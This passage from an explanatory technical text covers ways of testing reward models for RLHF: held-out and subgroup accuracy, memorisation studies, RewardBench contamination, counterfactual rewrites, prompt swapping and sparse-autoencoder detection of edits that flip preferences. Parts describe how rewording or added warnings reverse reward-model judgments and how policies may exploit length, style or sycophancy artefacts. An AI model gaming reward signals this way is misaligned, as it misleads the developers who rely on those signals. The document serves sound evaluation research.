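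To test the idea, Zamaraeva and colleagues had Tülu 3 write papers at three stages of its training. The phrase was no more common after DPO or reinforcement learning than after SFT. Preference training may still explain why commercial models, which are trained on different data, use the phrase so often, but outsiders can't check those models stage by stage. OpenAI could compare the rewards and the rate of goblin mentions during training, so its evidence is stronger on this point.

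Zamaraeva and colleagues also suggest why more comparisons of the same kind might not correct the habit. A rater may reasonably like "rather than" in a single answer, but comparing two answers can't measure how annoying the phrase becomes over a long text.

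## Testing on held-out comparisons

Developers can set some preference pairs aside before training and later measure how often the model agrees with the pairs' labels. A reward model agrees when it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. For a policy trained with DPO, the implicit reward serves as the score. The rate of agreement is called held-out accuracy, and random guessing would average 50%. Measuring it takes almost no extra work because the labels already exist.

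Randomly chosen test pairs contain the same artefacts as the training pairs. If the chosen answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs, a rule that always picks the longer answer scores 70%. A reward model that scores 75% does better than this rule, but it could reach that score in either of the two very different ways shown in the table. The last two columns assume that accuracy within each group stays the same when the mix of pairs changes.

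| Model | Accuracy where longer answer won | Accuracy where shorter answer won | Random split (70% longer) | Balanced set (50% longer) | Reversed set (30% longer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Leans on length | 95% | 28% | 75% | 62% | 48% |
| Unaffected by length | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The simplest remedy is to report accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer won and pairs where the shorter one did. This requires enough exceptions, meaning pairs where the shorter answer won. A test set of 1,000 pairs contains 300 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If a feature predicted 95% of the labels, there would be only 50 exceptions and the margin would be about 14 points. Datasets where GPT-4 wrote every chosen answer have no exceptions, so this method can't test for a preference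 for GPT-4's style.

A low score on the exceptions doesn't prove that the model has learned a shortcut, because wrong labels are also more common among them. Suppose that the better answer is longer in 90% of pairs, and that raters pick the wrong answer a quarter of the time, whatever its length. Longer answers then win 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25%, or 70%, of comparisons. A model that always recognised the better answer would agree with 96% of the labels where the longer answer won and 25% of those where the shorter one won. These scores, and its overall accuracy of 75%, would be almost the same as those of the model that relies on length. To tell the two models apart, developers could ask several careful raters to judge the exceptions again, which in this example would change three-quarters of those labels.

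A balanced test set contains equal numbers of pairs won by longer and shorter answers, so a length-only rule scores 50% on it. Developers can discard 400 of the 1,000 pairs to balance the set, or keep them all and average the two groups' accuracies. But balancing length doesn't control for bold text or a confident tone. Balancing five yes-or-no features together requires pairs for 32 combinations, some of which will have few or none. The balanced accuracy also doesn't estimate how often the model will agree with raters on ordinary prompts, where longer answers may really be better most of the time.

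### Choosing what to hold out

Randomly chosen test pairs can also share answers with training pairs. When InstructGPT's labellers ranked four answers, for example, they produced six pairs. If four of those pairs go into training and two into testing, the model has already been trained on every answer in the test pairs. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split.

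The same approach works for other sources of artefacts. Holding out raters tests whether the model has learned individual raters' habits, and holding out a prompt source tests whether it has learned a rule that applies only to the topics in its training prompts. Holding out answering models wastes more data, because the two answers in a pair can come from different models. PRISM's 21 models make 210 possible pairings. If a developer holds out five models, 120 pairings remain for training and 10 contain only held-out models. The other 80 combine a held-out model with a training model, so they belong in neither set.

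Accuracy may drop on a held-out group of raters because their tastes differ, rather than because the model has overfit. If every group of raters favours longer answers, none of these splits will reveal that the model does too. Developers therefore need to measure subgroup accuracy as well as split the data carefully. They also need to test the model in a different setting, where models trained with DPO can lose accuracy.

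### Which pairs a reward model memorises

A gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy shows that a model has memorised something, but not which pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues used their 25 overlapping training subsets to measure this one pair at a time. Each pair was in 20 subsets and absent from the other five. They define

counterfactual memorisation = TM − TG

where TM is the average probability of the correct label among models that trained on the pair, and TG is the average among models that didn't. If the La Paz pair has a TM of 0.9 and a TG of 0.6, its counterfactual memorisation is 0.3. A pair with 0.95 for both would have a value of zero, and so would a pair with 0.5 for both, so the researchers also examined TM and TG separately.

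The data included about 58,000 pairs from PRISM's 1,400 users and 137,000 pairs from 770 English-speaking users in Community Alignment. Each subset contained either all of a user's pairs or none of them, because otherwise a model could learn a user's tastes from some pairs and apply them to the rest.

The researchers then used language-processing tools and other language models to measure 84 features of each answer, covering length and complexity, emotion, politeness, sycophancy, human-likeness, the kind of conversational move, and behaviours such as complying or refusing. They added the datasets' information about users and answering models, and trained a small neural network to predict TM, TG and the difference between them. They used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among its inputs, to see which features mattered. The table gives the average size of each feature group's contribution.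 "Seen" refers to TM and "unseen" to TG, and only the relative sizes matter.

| Feature group | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Community, seen | Community, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | n/a | n/a |
| Information about the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
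| Complying, refusing and related behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The models became most confident about training pairs in which the user had strongly preferred one answer, but they couldn't recognise such easy cases among new pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They argue that a good model would handle easy pairs with general rules and memorise only the hard ones. They suggest that widening the gap between the scores of the two answers in an easy pair is a safe way to reduce the training loss.

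This finding is less secure than the name suggests. TM is a probability, so it can increase without the verdict changing. For example, widening a gap from 1.5 to 3 raises TM from 82% to 95%. The loss for the PRISM models also accounted for the strength of each user's preference, which could have produced some of the effect. The Community loss didn't, but for Community the researchers had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several users had answered. Holding out one of those users leaves the pair in training if another user judged the same answers.

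In PRISM, the strongest influence was which model had written each answer. The reward models ranked the 21 answering models much as users did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.85. When a usually preferred model lost a comparison, the reward models' performance fell moderately on training pairs and substantially on held-out pairs. They had apparently learned to favour certain models' styles and memorised the exceptions. Some of this may be harmless, since better models do write better answers, but a random split can't show how much because the same 21 models also wrote the test answers.

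In Community, the reward models performed much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users had similar topics and English proficiency to other users, but nearly all of them came from a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised traits of this wave through its members' prompts and choices. But education and recruitment wave overlap too closely for the analysis to separate them, and this group's choices may simply have been harder to predict. The second wave was only about 13% of users, so poor performance on this group would have little effect on overall accuracy.

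Length and compliance mattered about twice as much for unseen pairs as for seen ones, as we would expect if the models had memorised the exceptions in their training data, where a shorter or less compliant answer won. Researchers therefore have to measure subgroup accuracy on held-out pairs, because a model that gets only 28% of new exceptions right might get nearly all of the training exceptions right.

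The features explained 39% of the variation in counterfactual memorisation on PRISM and about a third on Community. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, as each TG value came from only five models. All the models were adapted from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by a method that updates about 2% as many parameters as full training, and earlier research suggests that models trained this way memorise less. When the team repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimates correlated strongly with the originals and the same feature groups were the most important. The larger model memorised slightly more but was hardly better on unseen pairs. The repeat experiment makes the findings more credible for small models, but provides little evidence about reward models with tens of billions of parameters.

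The team also overtrained the models on purpose. Held-out accuracy was highest after one pass through the data, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for Community, and fell to 63% and 69% after the three passes used in the study. A developer looking only at overall accuracy would have seen a drop of two or three points, but no sign that the models were relying on who had written an answer.

### RewardBench and its successor

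A developer's own held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Public benchmarks supply pairs from elsewhere and let outsiders compare reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the best-known benchmark, with 2,985 prompts about chat, reasoning and safety, each paired with one chosen and one rejected answer. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of the chat pairs come from existing evaluations, with hand-checked labels. Other pairs contrast working code with buggy code, or a refusal with a compliant answer. Some come from LLMBar, a collection designed to mislead evaluators.

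Scores on RewardBench soon became too high to separate the best models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from Skywork AI, led in October 2024 with 93.8%. By July 2025, a newer Skywork model had reached 97.8%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor, uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. The researchers found no overlap between these prompts and 20 common evaluations. Outside the Ties category, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest, so guessing gives 25%. This format also makes shortcuts less useful. A rule that picks the right answer over any one wrong answer 70% of the time would pick it over all three only 34% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The true figure would probably be higher because, for example, an answer that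 is longer than one wrong answer is more likely to be longer than the other two.

The table shows how the wrong answers go wrong in each category, with scores for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring model that Malik and colleagues list.

| Category | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them planted, that two AI judges both detect | 84.6% |
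| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | Incorrect results, identified by majority vote and then by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request the model should decline | 96.7% |
| Focus | 495 | They stray from the question, because the model answered an altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are equally right | 81.2% |

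The Ties category tests whether a reward model has arbitrary preferences between correct answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. To do well, a model must score them all above the wrong ones, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers' scores. A model would do badly if its scores for "red" and "green" differed more than its scores for "green" and a colour outside the rainbow.

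The construction could introduce its own artefacts. In the Focus category, the right answer is a reply to the original prompt and the wrong ones are replies to altered prompts. If altering a prompt also changes the style of the reply, a reward model could use the difference in style to find the right answer. Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but did not check every item. The very high scores in this category may mean that the task is easy, or that the answers contain such a cue.

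Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, and published scores had changed little by mid-2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the same Skywork model at 84.1% overall, the highest of the existing systems it compares. The next best, at 82.3%, is a 32-billion-parameter model that judges answers against written criteria. Averages from different papers aren't always comparable. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties category and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop its evaluation method.

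High benchmark scores can coexist with a strong preference for style. RM-Bench, another public test set, reports accuracy by subgroup. In its easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, in its normal pairs the styles match, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces these scores:

| Reward model | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
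|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B, version 0.2 | 67.6% | 42.1% | 71.9% | 88.9% |
| Nemotron 340B | 69.5% | 56.1% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 82.6% | 70.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8% | 86.5% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The model in the first row scored 94.3% on RewardBench but did worse than guessing on hard pairs, where style favours the wrong answer. The V2 models rely on style much less, though all of them are still less accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones. Reporting accuracy by difficulty also shows trade-offs that an average would hide. The Nemotron model is less accurate than the first model on easy pairs but 14 points more accurate on hard ones, and their averages differ by only 2 points.

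### Predicting the trained policy

Developers want a reward model that produces a good policy, so a benchmark is useful to them only if its scores predict how good the policy will be. Malik and colleagues tested this for two uses of a reward model. For best-of-n sampling, they used a Tülu 3 model to generate 16 answers to each question in seven evaluations, then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each question. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

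However, choosing from 16 answers applies little selection pressure, and overoptimisation may appear only under much stronger pressure. Also, most of the evaluations tested maths, coding, factual knowledge or the ability to follow exact instructions. A reward model that overrates lists could still pick the right answers to such questions, so the correlation doesn't show that a high-scoring reward model is free of artefacts.

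The benchmark was much less useful for predicting how well a reward model would work in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 model against 17 reward models and averaged its performance on nine tasks. The average was 54.1 before training, and 60.3 for a version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data. Decent reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, so a higher score within that range brought little benefit.

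RewardBench 2 helps developers reject bad reward models but not choose among the good ones, because some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies. This happened when the reward model and the policy started from different models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for a Tülu policy, although both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the finished reward model directly.

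*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found a negative correlation between the top models' scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the policies they produced. This correlation could be misleading because the top models' scores cover a narrow range. But developers may also have tuned their models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the team's own. They read this as a possible sign of such tuning.

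Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which affects the trained policy, so skewed or badly calibrated scores can go unnoticed.

The benchmark results also complicate the usual advice to train for a single pass through the data. Eight of Malik and colleagues' 18 best reward models were trained for two passes, whereas the performance of Verhoeven and colleagues' models peaked before the end of the first. The right number of passes seems to depend on the model and the data, so developers have to measure it.

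### Overlap between Skywork's data and RewardBench

A benchmark is a fair test only if the model hasn't already trained on its contents. In 2024, Nathan Lambert, who helped create RewardBench, learned that several of the benchmark's top models had trained on a Skywork dataset that shared prompts with it. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, which he posted on GitHub as natolambert, he traced most of the overlap to Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Its creators had given Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and let it generate the user's requests, some of which were identical to RewardBench prompts. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on those prompts, in which case the overlap could have arisen without Skywork or Magpie's creators copying anything from the benchmark.

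Lambert's script found the overlap by searching for shared sequences of at least seven words. It matched 673 RewardBench prompts, or about 23% of the benchmark, including 233 from a maths subset and 297 from coding subsets. Lambert then flagged models on the leaderboard that were known to have trained on the dataset.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), who developed the reward models, write in *Skywork-Reward* that the RewardBench team told them about some 5,000 suspect prompts. The developers removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, released the rest as version 0.2, and ran the script on two other popular datasets.

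| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.1 | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, version 0.2 | 460 | 445 |

Cleaning removed most of the suspect training prompts, but 460 benchmark prompts still had a match elsewhere in the data. Skywork's dataset wasn't unusual in overlapping with the benchmark. Preference 700K, which developers used to train many of the open models on the leaderboard, overlapped with more of it.

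After retraining on version 0.2, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 93.8% to 94.3%. The scores should have fallen if the models had benefited from the overlap. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's criteria for a good answer. The script also compared only prompts. A model trained on a benchmark question with other answers hasn't necessarily learned which of the benchmark's answers is right, and a seven-word match may be only a stock opening such as "I want you to act as a".

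The overlap therefore probably doesn't explain Skywork's lead, but Skywork could still have overfit to the benchmark in other ways. Liu and colleagues filtered the dataset further and reached 96.8% with the larger model, then withheld the improved models for more testing. They say it was unclear whether such scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

Searching for shared word sequences also misses paraphrased questions, and outsiders can't search data that a developer keeps private. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) indirectly tested Skywork's V2 models, whose training data the company hadn't released. He used 154 questions from JudgeBench, a public set of difficult comparisons. Each prompt tells the model to end by repeating its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters. The change should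 make no difference, because each answer still states its choice elsewhere.

| Skywork reward model | Original | After deletion | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2 Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Version 0.1 Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| Version 0.2 Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

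All five models got worse, but the one trained on 40 million pairs lost more than twice as much as any other. It fell from first place to second, behind the model trained on 26 million pairs. Wang takes this as evidence of overfitting to JudgeBench's template, possibly because the extra data contained similar material, but says the test isn't definitive. The two V2 Llama models' drops differ by about 14 questions, which is suggestive for a sample of this size but not strong evidence.

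Wang recommends that some benchmarks keep their data private, so that developers can't train on it or select training data to match it. But keeping the data private wouldn't remove artefacts from the benchmark. If the right answers in a private test set were usually longer, a rule that always picked the longer answer would still score well.

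## Testing by changing one feature at a time

Two answers in a held-out pair usually differ in many ways at once, so a preference between them rarely has a single explanation. In OpenAI's goblin audit, answers that mentioned goblins also tended to be more playful. A more direct test is to edit one answer so that only the suspected feature changes, then score both versions, which form a counterfactual pair. For example, a developer could add "Great question!" to the long La Paz answer. If nothing else differs, the phrase must be responsible for any change in score.

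A simple program can make some of these edits exactly. Zhang and colleagues removed bold text from answers, and Zhilin Wang deleted repeated answer letters from JudgeBench. But making an answer less technical or more agreeable means rewording it. Researchers usually ask a language model to do this, and it may change other features too.

### Why average scores mislead

Comparing the average scores of answers with and without a feature is easier than editing answers, but it can make a reward model appear to prefer a feature it ignores. Suppose a model gives accurate answers a score of 2 and inaccurate ones 0, regardless of length. If 80% of the long answers in a test set are accurate but only 50% of the short ones are, the long answers average 1.6 and the short ones 1.0. The gap of 0.6 looks like a preference for length, and a larger test set would only measure it more precisely. Lengthening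 an answer without changing its accuracy would leave its score unchanged, correctly showing that the model ignores length.

The correlation Singhal and colleagues found between reward and length on WebGPT has the same weakness, because it includes the effect of anything else that longer answers had more of.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define a feature's effect as the average of

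R(prompt, answer with the feature) − R(prompt, answer without it)

where R is the reward model's score and the two answers are identical in every other respect. They used GPT-4o to write the missing version of each answer, with instructions to change one attribute and nothing else. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos as well.

To see how much this matters, the researchers tested a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The table follows one of these reviews, with typos in 30% of its words.

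| Version of the review | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

When the original is compared with the first rewrite, starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points, but the typos cause the difference. RATE compares the two rewrites instead. GPT-4o removed the typos from both, so the estimated effect is zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple difference in averages both became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

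They also tested a sentiment classifier, which should respond to whether a review is positive and not to its length. They selected sets of reviews in which the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The difference in averages showed a growing effect of length, while RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must be the same, on average, whether it adds or removes the feature, and the reward for those side effects must simply add to the reward for the feature. Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives an unbiased estimate under these conditions. Fixing typos satisfies the first assumption, but changing the length of an answer may not, because the rewriter may add examples to lengthen an answer and delete them to shorten it. RATE then measures the combined effect of length and content.

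When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the differences in average reward. They conclude that length bias in rewards may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. They also tested a model whose developers had tried to remove an earlier model's length bias. Based on RATE's estimates, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the newer model may have started to penalise complexity.

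A small preference for length can still do harm, because it can grow large when a policy trains against it. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how their estimates relate to the behaviour of a trained policy.

### Comparing models with people

Adding a list to an answer can show that a reward model's score depends on lists, but not whether it should. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared how models and people judged the same edited pairs. It studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

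For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. Following RATE, they had it rewrite each answer to increase the feature and then rewrite the result to reduce it. The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology.

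The team reports two measures. Skew is the percentage of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the percentage in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of three people. The ideal skew is the same as people's own, which may not be 50% because people may have good reasons to prefer one version.

The test used four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data. On average, they scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, the vaguer one in about 61%, the longer one in 60.1% and the one with more jargon in 47.5%. Across all five features, their rankings differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time.

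The 89.5% figure is the weakest evidence of a fault, because people chose the structured answers about as often and miscalibration was lowest for this feature, at roughly 15%. The evidence is stronger for length, where people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time, and for jargon, where they chose the technical version 20.9% of the time. The reward models chose the technical version about half the time, so their error was failing to penalise jargon as people did. If models and people had chosen independently at these rates, they would have disagreed on about 49% of the jargon pairs. They actually disagreed on over 50%, so the models' choices gave no indication of which technical answers people would accept.

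Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which differed most from people on length and vagueness. The judges also preferred the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. A model can prefer sycophantic answers as often as people do, but on different questions.

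Some of that disagreement is probably noise in the human votes. The team measures agreement among raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would average 75%. Agreement was 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, but the comparison with chance is rough because raters could also vote for a tie. When raters agree this little, even an excellent model will often differ from the majority on a single pair. Skew is more reliable because it averages over all the pairs.

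With 100 pairs per feature, each skew has a margin of error of about 10 points. Using four models doesn't reduce it much, because all four are tested on the same questions and edits. The reward models' 60.1% for length is therefore barely distinguishable from 50%, which would mean no preference, but it is clearly higher than people's 33.7%. More pairs would reduce the margin, and the rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues spent roughly $60 on rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice. Human judgements cost much more. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid a dollar per judgement. A 3-point margin would need about 1,070 pairs, so with three judgements per pair it would cost about $3,200 per feature.

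### When an edit changes more than one thing

The vagueness pairs show how hard it is to change a single feature. For the second rewrite, GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer more precise and to explain one relevant aspect in greater depth. The two versions therefore differ in quality by design, and a good reward model should usually prefer the specific one. This is a fair test of whether a model recognises a worse answer, but it doesn't isolate a feature unrelated to quality.

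In the example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the question is how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer describes particular methods in ordinary prose, while the vague one lists labelled points such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". The reward models scored the vague answer higher, but they also strongly favour structured answers, so the labels may have raised its score. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge. They knew what the study was testing, so their votes are less independent than those of the recruited raters.

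In the structure test, the instruction listed for removing structure asks GPT-4o to remove language that agrees with the user. This is probably a misprint, because people and models agreed on most of these pairs, which suggests the difference in structure was easy to see. If the team did use that instruction, the 89.5% figure measures something other than structure.

Developers can catch some of these problems by reading a sample of the rewritten pairs and measuring features they didn't intend to change, such as the number of list items in the vagueness pairs. Reber and colleagues recommend revising the instructions until the edits look right, but concede that the final judgement is subjective.

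### From the training data to a correction

To find out where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen in 54.4% of cases. In the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that models amplify slight patterns in their training data.

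The averages hide large differences between features, since people liked structure and disliked jargon. Jargon also doesn't fit the explanation well, because the training labels slightly favoured it but the reward models chose it in slightly less than half of the edited pairs. Many of the training answers with jargon may have been better for other reasons, and the models may have learned those reasons instead.

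The paper describes the Skywork labels as human, but some of them probably aren't. The collection includes HelpSteer2, which people rated, and pairs from Magpie Ultra, the synthetic dataset that Lambert linked to RewardBench. The 65.5% figure may therefore partly reflect the preferences of a model used for labelling.

To correct the reward models, the team created training pairs that penalise each feature. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

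| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Only the improvements in miscalibration for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance would explain. But the confidence intervals may be too wide, because they treat the tests before and after training as separate samples even though both used the same pairs.

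The results for structure and sycophancy show a weakness in the method, which penalises the feature in every new pair, whether or not it suited the question. The reward models already matched people's preferences on structure, so training them to score it lower made the match worse. Developers would need to compare a model's preferences with people's first and correct only the features on which the two differ.

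The models may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon, in which case the correction would work less well on jargon that occurs naturally. But they can't have succeeded just by rejecting everything GPT-4o had rewritten, because both versions in each test pair were rewrites.

Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced the skew, from 60.1% to 45.2% for length and from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, which is close to the 20.9% for people. Scores on RewardBench fell by about 0.9% on average. The team didn't train a policy against the corrected models, so we don't know whether its answers would have improved.

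### Scoring answers under the wrong prompt

Another test changes the prompt but keeps the same answers. Suppose a reward model scores the long La Paz answer 1.5 above the short one. A developer replaces the question with a request for a poem about snow, and the long answer still scores 1.2 higher. Neither answer fits the new prompt, so most of the original preference can't depend on what the user asked. The training method RRM uses mismatched answers like these to discourage such preferences.

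The developer should compare the gap between the two answers' scores under each prompt, because the scores are meaningful only relative to each other. If the La Paz answers each lost 3 points under the poem prompt, the model's preference between them would not change.

Scores shift together like this when the prompt changes. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, then averaged the scores of answers written for the same original prompt. The correlation between these averages and average human ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, depending on the model, to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction. But answers to the same original prompt still received similar scores, so part of each score came from the text of the answer alone. We can't tell from this experiment whether the ranking within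 each group survived, because it compares groups of answers to different prompts.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined how reward models for mathematics rank solutions. These models were trained to predict whether a solution is correct, not which of two solutions is preferred. Removing the question changed the rankings less than removing half of the working did. Removing the question also made little difference when the reward model chose the best of 16 solutions. Average accuracy across four benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for the policy on its own.

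A reward model can have a good reason to score an answer similarly without the question, though. A worked solution often repeats the numbers in the problem, so the model can check the arithmetic without seeing the question. The long La Paz answer likewise names the city and the temperature. Giving the model a different question is a stricter test because the answer can no longer supply the question's details. Xu and colleagues found that scores changed more when they shuffled the questions than when they removed them, and changed the most when they put random numbers into the original questions.

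Swapping prompts reveals preferences for length, lists or a confident tone without researchers having to name these features first. It also picks up legitimate preferences, such as one for grammatical sentences or true statements, and it misses any artefact that depends on the prompt. For example, a sycophantic model rewards agreement with the user's opinion, so this preference may not show up if the new prompt leaves that opinion out.

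### Looking inside the reward model

Prompt swapping can show that a preference doesn't depend on the question, but not what causes it. Sparse autoencoders might help identify the cause. Movva and colleagues used one with 32 features to describe differences between answers. Researchers can also apply sparse autoencoders to a reward model's internal activations, with many thousands of features, and could in principle find unsuspected features that raise scores.

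*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether a reward model's correct rankings of answer pairs can be reversed without changing what the answers say. In one method, GPT-4o repeatedly reworded the parts of each answer that most affected the score until the preference reversed. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better answer, for example that it "may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse one.

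They then trained a small classifier to recognise the altered pairs, using either the reward model's ordinary activations or sparse-autoencoder features. They also trained a correction that uses those features to adjust the score. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model on HH-RLHF pairs. The "unfamiliar edits" are rewordings by Claude, or warnings and endorsements phrased differently.

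| Measure | Rewording | Added warning and endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct preferences reversed | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Detection accuracy, ordinary activations | 50.9% | 68.9% |
| Detection accuracy, autoencoder features | 94.6% | 93.9% |
| Detection accuracy, autoencoder features, unfamiliar edits | 72.5% | 83.1% |
| Reversed preferences corrected | 20.5% | 81.3% |
| Reversed preferences corrected, unfamiliar edits | 17.8% | 68.7% |

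The autoencoder made the altered pairs much easier to detect, and some of the advantage carried over to unfamiliar edits. The correction left about 94–96% of the model's originally correct preferences unchanged. It worked far better on the added sentences than on rewording, probably because rewording affects features that also carry meaning.

GPT-4o was searching for wording that would reverse preferences, so the 41% figure isn't the rate for ordinary paraphrases. The other test assumes that people would ignore the added sentences, but a reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it came with a warning.

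The classifier learned from edits the researchers had designed, so this method can't yet find artefacts that nobody has listed. The researchers leave detection without such examples to future work. High accuracy also doesn't identify the cause. Wang and colleagues' linear classifier separated chosen answers from rejected ones very well, but the shortcut remained unknown.

Developers can learn more by using one method to identify a possible feature and another to test it. For example, Movva and colleagues' analysis suggested that Community Alignment's labels penalise mentions of sustainability. To test a reward model trained on those labels, a developer could add a sentence about sustainability to answers about packaging, where it is relevant, and to answers about football, where it isn't. If the model scored both sets of answers lower with the sentence added, it would have learned to penalise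 the topic itself, whereas if it scored only the football answers lower, it would have learned to penalise irrelevant content.

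## Testing on prompts unlike the training prompts

Controlled edits usually require someone to choose a feature first. Developers can instead test a model on prompts from a source not used in its training and see whether it still picks the right answers.

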